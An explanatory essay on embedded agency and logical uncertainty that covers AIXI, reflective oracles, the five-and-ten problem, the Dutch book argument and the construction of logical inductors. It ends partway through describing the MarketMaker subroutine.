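# Embedded agency, logical uncertainty and bounded rationality

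## What an embedded agent is

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the environment they act on. People, animals and robots are all embedded agents. Each is smaller than the world around it, is made of the same kind of matter, and has limited time to think. Standard theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its environment and knows every consequence of what it believes. Economists noticed this mismatch long ago, and Herbert Simon was writing about "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019) gave the subject its present form in *Embedded Agency*. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant were then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, they first released the text in 2018 with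 a shorter hand-drawn version, published the paper early in 2019, and substantially revised every version in August 2020.

### The agent outside the world

Expected utility theory represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as numbers called utilities. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rational action is the one with the highest expected utility. For example, a grower might think there is a 20 per cent chance of frost tonight, which would destroy $1,000 of fruit if she left her vines uncovered. Her expected loss from leaving them uncovered is $200, so she should cover them if covers cost $100.

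The probabilities change with evidence according to Bayes' rule. Suppose a die has six, eight or twelve sides, and each possibility starts at one third. Someone rolls it out of sight and reports a seven. This rules out the six-sided die. An eight-sided die rolls a seven with probability 1/8 and a twelve-sided die with probability 1/12, so their probabilities become 3/5 and 2/5. Learning in this model means ruling out hypotheses and reweighting the rest, and Bayes' rule never adds a hypothesis that was missing at the start.

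In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this picture to its limit with AIXI, an ideal agent whose hypotheses are all the computable environments there are. At each step AIXI sends out an action *a* and gets back an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Its choice at step *k*, where *m* is the last step, is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

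The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program for a universal computer *U*, and the last sum runs over the programs that, given AIXI's actions, print exactly those observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ(*q*) has a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so each extra bit halves its weight. Programs that get the past wrong are eliminated, as the six-sided die was. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima average over the environment's possible responses and pick the best action at every step.

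No computer could run AIXI, because no program can work out in general what all other programs will eventually print. The environments AIXI reasons about are all computable, so AIXI is more powerful than anything in them.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what is wrong with this. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his head the whole of every game he might be playing, and the only thing he doesn't know is which one it is. He never has to think about himself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him dualistic, and AIXI is a good theory of them.

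Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and she differs from Alexei in four ways. She has no fixed input and output channels, because her choices are themselves facts about the environment. She is smaller than the environment. She can reason about herself and change herself, for better or worse. She is also made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and those parts can break or work against each other. These differences are connected. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain a second Emmy running the same code, in which case both make the same choice.

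Being embedded creates four problems for an agent. *Decision theory* concerns how to choose when the world is not a function of the agent's choice. For example, if Emmy is certain that she will take a $10 bill, taking the $5 bill beside it has probability zero, and the usual formula for what would happen if she took the $5 bill divides zero by zero. *Embedded world-models* concerns how to form useful beliefs about a world too big to fit in the agent's head. *Robust delegation* concerns how to build a successor, or grow into a later self, that is more capable and still pursues the agent's goals. *Subsystem alignment* concerns how to keep the agent's own parts, including any that a search process produces by accident, from pursuing goals of their own.

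### A model that has to fit inside its subject

World-models are where the ordinary account of rational belief gives way. An exact model of Emmy's world would include an exact model of Emmy, and that alone would need as much room as the whole of Emmy. The rest of the world has nowhere to go. Nor can she fall back on Bayesian uncertainty, which would require her to store every way the world might be when she has no space for even one of them. (She might hold a compact description of the world, its physics and its starting state, and be unable to work out what follows from it. That is logical uncertainty, a problem of its own.)

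So Emmy has to do without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under this assumption, a Bayesian will with probability one eventually predict the future about as well as someone who knew the truth from the start, even if the future doesn't resemble the past.

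Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, an agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever. They may also be badly calibrated, so that events the agent gives a 90 per cent chance happen half the time. The agent's estimates of averages and hidden variables can go wrong, as can its conclusions about cause and effect.

A fair coin can produce both the swinging and the bad calibration. Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 25 per cent of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. Over a long run of fair flips, that lead wanders without limit in both directions. After 10,000 flips, a lead of about 80 in either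 direction is typical, and the reasoner then favours one of two false hypotheses at odds of 3^80 to 1. Later the lead reverses, and she becomes just as sure of the other. Throughout, she puts the chance of heads on the next flip near 75 or 25 per cent, although heads come up half the time.

Even if none of a Bayesian forecaster's hypotheses is true, she still has one guarantee, a limit on how much worse she can predict than any one of them. Suppose she loses log₂(1/*p*) bits whenever something happens to which she gave probability *p*, and one of her hypotheses, *h*, started with a prior of 1/8. Her probability for any sequence of evidence is a weighted average over all her hypotheses, so it is at least one eighth of the sequence's probability under *h*. In logarithms, this means her total loss exceeds that of *h* by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however long the sequence runs. Demski and Garrabrant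 compare the hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts more as they outpredict her. By the time her loss exceeds that of *h* by three bits, her predictions match those of *h*. AIXI therefore has bounded loss relative to every computable predictor, even in a world that is not itself computable.

How reassuring this bound is depends on how good the experts are. The reasoner with the coin never falls more than one bit behind the better of her two hypotheses, but both are poor, and after 10,000 flips she is about 2,000 bits behind anyone who predicted fifty-fifty every time. The bound also covers only predictions. A forecaster learns how every forecast turned out, whereas an agent sees only what followed from the action it took. The optimality results for AIXI's actions that Demski and Garrabrant cite all assume realizability again. AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment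 is drawn from AIXI's own prior, but this is nearly true by definition. A variant that partly randomises its actions does as well as possible in the long run, provided that the environment behaves like some probabilistic program.

### When the world contains other reasoners

Realizability is hard to believe for a single agent and can be contradictory for several. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will read the map and then build the road differently to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. Two rock-paper-scissors players who can predict each other face the same problem. If each tries to predict the other by simulating them, each must also simulate the other's simulation, and neither ever finishes.

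Game theorists avoid this problem by using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to pick each move with probability 1/3. But this approach assumes that the players already know each other's strategies. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonable prior under which players who start out ignorant give positive probability to each other's real behaviour, and can therefore learn it. AIXI's prior doesn't solve the problem because AIXI is not computable, so if two AIXIs meet, neither has the other among its hypotheses.

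Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a very general solution in 2015, the reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will ever halt. Oracles normally form a hierarchy, in which each can answer questions about machines lower in the hierarchy but not about machines that use the oracle itself. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use it. The questions take the form "does this machine output 1 with probability above *p*?", and the answer must be right unless the probability is exactly *p*, when the oracle may randomise.

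A machine designed to defeat the oracle queries it about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the machine outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and a random answer is legitimate.

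If every agent has access to such an oracle, the agents become the same kind of object as the environments they reason about, so a single prior can cover both. The drawback is that these agents, like AIXI, have unlimited processing power.

### Whether such a theory is any use

Demski and Garrabrant present a quarrel between a programmer and a theoretical computer scientist. The programmer complains that the failings of AIXI and oracles hardly matter, because nobody was ever going to run AIXI or consult an oracle. The theorist replies that an abstract model helps people understand a phenomenon that will also turn up in the programs they do run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist and want to understand Emmy, whether or not they get a program. They add that an idealisation can leave out what one hoped to understand. AIXI helps explain agents that do roughly Bayesian updating over a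 roughly adequate set of hypotheses, but Emmy has to solve several problems of a different kind.

A harder objection accepts that theory is valuable but doubts that this theory has much to do with neural networks, which engineers train on data without building from any theory of agency. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, comes close to this objection in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*. His questions for discussion include whether researchers go back and forth between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models "a bit too easily", and whether agency is a good abstraction in the first place, but he does not answer them. Demski and Garrabrant give the objection some support when they note in a footnote that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of agency.

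They worry that the people building a powerful system will be poorly placed to understand it if their basic concepts of agency are confused, though they say openly that they have not argued the case in full. They do not predict that some future system will fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals". In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student among the safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, makes a related argument from the engineering side. He explains that assurance begins by drawing a boundary between a system and its environment, and argues that anyone who applies such methods to advanced AI immediately faces the questions of agent foundations, the field to which embedded agency belongs. If he is right, engineers have a reason to want the theory, but it would still be an open question whether the existing theory can tell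 them where to draw that boundary.

MIRI has largely given up on the programme. According to MIRI's own timeline, its research from 2013 to 2018 centred on foundational mathematics. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the existing directions would produce results in time. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Demski, posting as abramdemski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. In December 2025 MIRI (2025) described its main work as communications and governance, with "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" continuing. Soares and Yudkowsky's stated reason was a lack of time,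 and the problems remain open.

### Embedded versions of AIXI

Formal work has continued elsewhere, some of it involving AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter. The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it treat its own actions as more data, subject to the same laws as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined that assumption in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and found that the truth is more complicated.

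They call the modified agent joint AIXI and test it in about the simplest environment possible, where the reward is a copy of the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct string of rewards falls towards zero as the string grows. Ordinary AIXI's model does not have this problem. Joint AIXI's model does learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, if the underlying distribution is rescaled so that its predictions at each step sum to one. The unscaled version reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. Environments with randomness remain an open problem. The negative result also depends on an adversary choosing the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose the harmful ones.

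Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI, the version with access to a reflective oracle, more favorably, partly because it is easier to approximate. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can print guesses at the oracle's answers that eventually settle, though the program can never detect that they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, proves that such oracles exist for machines with any finite set of output symbols.

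*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) is a more ambitious attempt. It describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each including the agent's own behaviour. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and treats its actions as evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent of this kind expects its copy to choose as it does, so it can rationally cooperate. The preference for short programs supports this expectation, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents. Causal decision theorists will reject this reasoning, because they think an agent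 should consider only what its action causes, and cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to secure the grain of truth, and they prove that their agents converge on an approximate equilibrium in which each agent's policy is close to the best given its own beliefs. They also see a similarity to agents built on foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current AI systems, since both kinds of agent use a single model to predict actions and observations. This partly answers the doubt about neural networks, but only by analogy, because the theorems are about exact Bayesian reasoners and, as Meulemans and colleagues observe, developers typically use the predictive model only as a starting point for training by reward.

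Unlike ordinary AIXI, reflective AIXI can include itself in its model of the world. But it still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main and serious limitation. An embedded agent like Emmy could have a good hypothesis about her world and run out of time before working out what it implied.

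## Why probability theory assumes logical omniscience

Standard probability theory can't represent the uncertainty of someone who has a good hypothesis but hasn't worked out what it implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An onlooker knows which program the computer runs but not what the output will be. If the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, her uncertainty is empirical, and she can resolve it only by looking at the coin. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she hasn't done the calculation, her uncertainty is logical. She already has all the information she needs and can get to the answer by thinking.

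Most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, as Soares and Fallenstein remarked in the paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced. They added that nobody had a satisfactory theory of this uncertainty.

### A digit of π

The difficulty comes from the axioms of probability. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, no probability is below zero, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities when A and B are incompatible. Probabilities that obey these axioms are called coherent.

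It follows that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Whenever A is true B is true as well, and B may also be true without A, so

$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \geq P(A).$$

If A implies B, a coherent reasoner must consider B at least as probable as A. For example, she can't think a stranger is more likely to be a Belgian dentist than to be a dentist. The same rule applies to mathematical claims. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic can derive it from any starting point, including "1 + 1 = 2". So "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and the reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and she must give φ probability zero. In neither case can she give φ a probability of 10 per cent, although that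 is the sensible answer for anyone who hasn't computed the digit.

A coherent reasoner must therefore be logically omniscient, which means she knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. She can still be unsure about undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. As *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains, the logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent distribution is a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways of marking sentences true or false. These ways differ on undecidable sentences but agree on the digits of π.

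### Bets she is certain to lose

One response is to give up coherence. The best-known argument against this is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed around 1930. They treated a probability as a price. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.6 will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose she gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. A bookie can sell her both tickets for a total of $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever the weather, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and only coherent probabilities are safe from every Dutch book.

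Now suppose that φ is true and she gives it 10 per cent. A bookie who has computed the digit buys a ticket from her for 10 cents and collects a dollar. The digit is 7 in every possible world, so her loss of 90 cents was certain. A loss to a bookie with a better weather forecast would not have been certain, because the weather could have turned out differently. As Garrabrant and colleagues report, the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookie can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A reasoner must therefore be logically omniscient to avoid every Dutch book.

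But this loss doesn't seem to make her irrational. She could have spotted the mistake with the two rain tickets by comparing her own prices, whereas spotting this one would have taken a long calculation, which may have cost more than the 90 cents.

### Good, Savage and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherence requires omniscience, and proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could satisfy. In 1967 Leonard Savage, who had developed one of the standard sets of axioms for expected utility theory, raised the problem against his own theory. To comply with it, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox. Savage also listed formal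 conditions for a better theory, including, roughly, that a reasoner with no other information should match her probability for a claim to how often similar claims are true, which gives 10 per cent for φ.

The philosopher Hacking replied in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, that Savage's problem was "entirely general" and concerned every logical consequence. He proposed holding people only to the implications they have discovered. A person may give A a higher probability than B only until she learns that A implies B. He weakened the Dutch book argument to match this requirement.

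This removes the absurd demand, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what probabilities to assign before anyone has found the proof. Under Hacking's rule, a person who hasn't computed the digit may assign a probability of 10 per cent, but she may also assign 99 per cent.

A problem of the same name arises in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge that Jaakko Hintikka founded in 1962. In Hintikka's models, a person knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with her information. If A is true in all those worlds and A implies B, then B is true in all of them too, so her knowledge is closed under consequence. She also knows every logical truth, since these hold in every world. Knowledge in this sense is all or nothing, so an epistemic logician can deny closure and say that the person doesn't know φ, while someone who works with probabilities must still assign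 φ a probability.

### Mercury's orbit

Omniscience also makes trouble for the ordinary use of evidence in science. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it, and physicists took it as strong evidence for his theory. Bayes' rule makes that puzzling. For a theory *T* and evidence *E*,

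$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)}.$$

If the evidence *E* is already certain, then *P*(*E*) and *P*(*E* | *T*) are both 1, so conditioning on *E* leaves the probability of the theory *T* unchanged. Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980 as an objection to Bayesian accounts of science.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that what physicists learned in 1915 was that general relativity implies Mercury's orbit. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* builds on Garber's treatment and redescribes the problem as one of "new explanation of common knowledge". Suppose a physicist gives the new theory a 20 per cent chance and hasn't yet derived the orbit from it. She thinks the derivation would succeed with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. When it succeeds, the theory's probability rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. This is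 an ordinary Bayesian update, but she could make it only because she was unsure what the theory implied. A logically omniscient physicist would already have known that the theory implied the orbit, and would have learned nothing in 1915. Eells later found flaws in Garber's arguments, but the case remains a good reason to want probabilities for logical facts.

### Learning from proofs

An obvious way to avoid assuming logical omniscience is to start the reasoner with computable probabilities that don't account for most of mathematics and have her treat each new proof as evidence. She conditions on the theorem just as she would on the result of a coin flip, and she will become more coherent as she sees more proofs.

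A reasoner whose probabilities are computable has to start out incoherent. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computable distribution is coherent with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If one existed, a program could go through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic, accepting each sentence or its negation so that everything accepted so far has a joint probability above zero. At least one of the two always meets this condition, and a program that can compute the probabilities to any accuracy will eventually find it. The accepted sentences would then form a computable set that is complete, consistent and in agreement with the axioms, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows is impossible.

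Some coherent distributions, like some reflective oracles, are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to them. Mercier and colleagues consider these useless to finite beings. At any finite stage, the program's guess may be far from the limit, and nobody can tell how far or in which direction.

So the reasoner's prior, according to Demski and Garrabrant, contains no correct hypothesis. This is the same failure of realizability, and conditioning doesn't fix it. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can make her probabilities rise and fall forever without telling her anything false. The basic trick, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, works on any computable prior that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem probability zero.

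Suppose she gives even odds to a sentence *x*. The troll finds a theorem *y* that she hasn't recognised as a theorem and thinks only 50 per cent likely if *x* is true. Since *y* is a theorem, so is "*x* implies *y*", and he shows her a proof of it. The proof rules out the cases in which *x* is true and *y* is false, which made up half the probability of *x*, but it rules out no cases in which *x* is false. Her odds on *x* fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and after ten such proofs they are at most 1:1,024. He can raise them again with theorems of the form "not-*x* implies *y*".

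He can always find another theorem to which she gives no more than 50 per cent on the assumption of *x*. If she gave every theorem more than 50 per cent on that assumption, she would give every refutable sentence less than 50 per cent. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing her probabilities, and logicians have proved that no program can do this. Demski compares the effect to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and people who hear of it may come to doubt the axiom.

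*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's solution. His prior comes from drawing sentences at random, one after another, and rejecting any that contradict earlier ones by simple propositional logic. He treats this sequence as the order in which proofs will arrive. When a proof appears, the reasoner conditions on both the theorem and its place in the sequence, say fortieth. Any sentence that is still undecided might be drawn next, so no troll can push its probability below the chance of that draw. The reasoner's beliefs also converge on a coherent distribution, provided that every logical truth and every theorem eventually arrives. Demski and Garrabrant's warning that beliefs "wildly oscillate" therefore applies to reasoners who condition on the theorem alone, not to every Bayesian who learns from proofs.

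Convergence is a weak standard, though. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that, until she runs a program, a reasoner could be certain both that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

A reasoner might also hope to generalise. Having checked that *n*² + *n* is even for a great many values of *n*, she should become confident that it always is. Gaifman's version of this idea is that her probability for a true universal statement should approach 1 as the examples she has seen grow to include every case. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved that this conflicts with other things one would want. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no reasoner can satisfy all of these conditions:

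- A program can approximate her ideal beliefs, the ones she would reach with unlimited time.
- She is non-dogmatic, which means that she avoids extreme confidence about mathematical statements without a proof.
- She generalises from examples as Gaifman proposed.
- Her ideal beliefs are coherent in a very weak sense.

If her ideal beliefs have to be fully coherent, the conflict arises even without the condition on dogmatism. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes what goes wrong. A reasoner who becomes certain of true statements of the form "for every *x*, such-and-such holds" will end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true statements of the form "for every *x* there is a *y*". ("For every number there is a larger prime" has this form.)

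Mercier and colleagues study a stronger condition, also Gaifman's, which ties the probability of every "there is" statement to the probabilities of its instances. They prove that the only distribution that satisfies it and is coherent with Peano arithmetic gives probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. No program can compute that distribution, even in the limit, so any computable approach has to drop one of the requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues chose to give up Gaifman's kind of generalisation.

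### The agent that proves it should take $5

Logical omniscience is especially awkward for an agent that has to choose. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code knows what it will do, so it runs into Emmy's division by zero when it considers doing anything else. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that even a limited agent, which doesn't know its choice until it has made it, may not avoid this problem. The agent, *A*, can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the universe, *U*, pays out whatever the agent takes. Each program can refer to the other's code.

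```
A():
    for a long time, look for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 implies U() = x) and (A() = 10 implies U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if there is a proof with x greater than y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent takes the $10 by default and switches only if it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe.

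The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some sentence *P* would make *P* true, then the system can prove *P* itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10 it gets 0". Suppose there is a proof of *P*. The agent will find it, compare 5 with 0, and take the $5. It gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true. The agent's proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves *P*, and the agent takes the $5.

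Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the agent's belief about what happens if it takes the $10 is true only because it won't take it. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, since the mistake depends on a long search. A logically omniscient agent can't avoid the problem, but other agents can run into it too.

One of several possible repairs is to drop the bias in the code and have the agent look for any proof of what each action yields, shortest first, and then take the better action. This works in this tiny universe because the genuine proofs are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If we replace *U* with a convoluted program that provably does the same thing, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

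Another suggestion is that a real agent is never completely sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty often doesn't rule out the spurious proof. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the case it considers 95 per cent likely. The uncertainty may also mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It predicts that going right would be disastrous, because it would then be insane. It therefore goes left every time, even if the right-hand path is perfectly good.

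A more promising fix is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at times it can't predict. Over many similar games it can learn what the actions lead to, again assuming something like realizability. But taking an action at random can have different effects from taking it as a policy. Suppose the agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it and may see no point in punishing an anomaly. A policy of stealing would cost the agent the job, but it won't learn this from experiments that only show it the effects of random thefts.

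People take the $10 without difficulty. Someone sure of taking it may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this odd prediction is harmless. Nobody has yet explained exactly what she does that the formal agent doesn't.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Many philosophers accept that real people can't be logically omniscient but defend the requirement as an ideal. On their view, coherence describes a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, much as a physicist describes a frictionless surface. Someone who assigns φ a probability of 10 per cent when it is true isn't to blame, but she falls short of the ideal and would do better to be closer to it.

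Closeness to the ideal ranks real reasoners badly. Suppose φ is true and two students haven't computed the digit. One gives φ a probability of 10 per cent, and the other gives it 99 per cent on a hunch. The second is much closer to omniscience. Judging the students over many digits helps. About a tenth of the digits of π that people have computed are sevens, so someone who says 10 per cent every time has an average squared error of 0.09, against about 0.88 for someone who says 99 per cent every time. But the ideal then supplies only the correct answers. It doesn't tell a student which questions to group together before she knows the answers or, as Savage asked, how long to think about each.

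A student also cannot check her progress towards the ideal, because of a result Mercier and colleagues prove about limit-computable distributions. They suggest a more modest requirement, that anyone who has learned both A and that A implies B should be certain of B. Most people would accept this, but like Hacking's rule, it allows the 99 per cent.

Human mathematicians seem to reason well without logical omniscience, and Demski and Garrabrant ask what makes their reasoning good "if not immunity to making bad bets". One possible answer is that good reasoning only has to avoid the bad bets that a bookie can work out quickly.

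## How logical induction works and where it falls short

Garrabrant and colleagues built their theory on this idea. They kept the Dutch book argument but limited the bookie to strategies that a program can produce in polynomial time, meaning the program's running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

### The criterion

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The list for day *n*, *P*ₙ, gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. As in the Dutch book argument, the prices are the reasoner's probabilities. She will buy or sell shares in a sentence at these prices, and each share pays $1 if the sentence is true. By day *n*, a deductive process has produced a finite set of proven sentences, *D*ₙ, which grows over time. For example, *D*ₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

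A trader is a procedure that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule that turns the prices so far into orders to buy or sell particular numbers of shares.

Most of the sentences a trader holds are still undecided, so its holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every world that is still plausible. A world marks each sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day *n* if it makes everything in *D*ₙ true and respects "and", "or" and "not". It may contradict arithmetic in ways that nobody has yet discovered. Let *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) be the value in world *W* of everything the trader has bought and sold by day *n*, including the cash. The trader exploits the market if the set

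$$\{\,W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Its possible losses then stay within a fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process outputs the sentence on day 10. On day 9, the trader has still lost $4.50 in some plausible worlds. From day 10, it has lost money in none of them. Its ten shares cost $5 and are worth $10, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that, so it exploits the market.

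A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, paying $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. This is why shares are valued by plausible worlds. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would merely predict which sentences are provable, whereas one that values shares by plausible worlds can also give unprovable sentences sensible prices.

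### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, and give an algorithm for one. The main difficulty is that the prices have to allow for trades that depend on those same prices.

Suppose a sentence χ is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents, and a share of χ is worth $1 if χ is true and nothing if it is false. A trader that bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would profit whatever price the reasoner set. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price can make only a tiny change in the order. A trader that buys χ at 49 cents and sells it at 51 must then order nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. In effect, traders can respond to prices only with limited precision.

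The algorithm begins by listing all the polynomial-time traders. It does this by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and ignoring any program that overruns. Nobody can tell in advance which traders will do well or how much money they will need to survive early losses, so the algorithm tries each one with every whole-dollar budget. A subroutine called Budgeter shrinks a trader's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget of *b* dollars in any plausible world. Another, TradingFirm, merges all these budgeted traders into one:

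$$\text{TradingFirm}_n = \sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\,\text{Budgeter}_n(b,\ \text{trader } k).$$

A program can compute the sum because only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*, and a trader places the same orders under every budget too large to limit it.

The weights limit the firm's losses to the sum of *b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*) over all *k* and *b*, which is $2. If any trader on the list exploits the market, it can also do so under some large enough budget. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, so it exploits the market too. The reasoner therefore only has to keep the firm from exploiting the market.

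The last subroutine, MarketMaker, takes the firm's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which it can't profit. Imagine adjusting a list of prices *V* by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at *V*, and stopping at 0 and 1:

$$V'(\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi) + T_n(V)[\varphi])\big).$$

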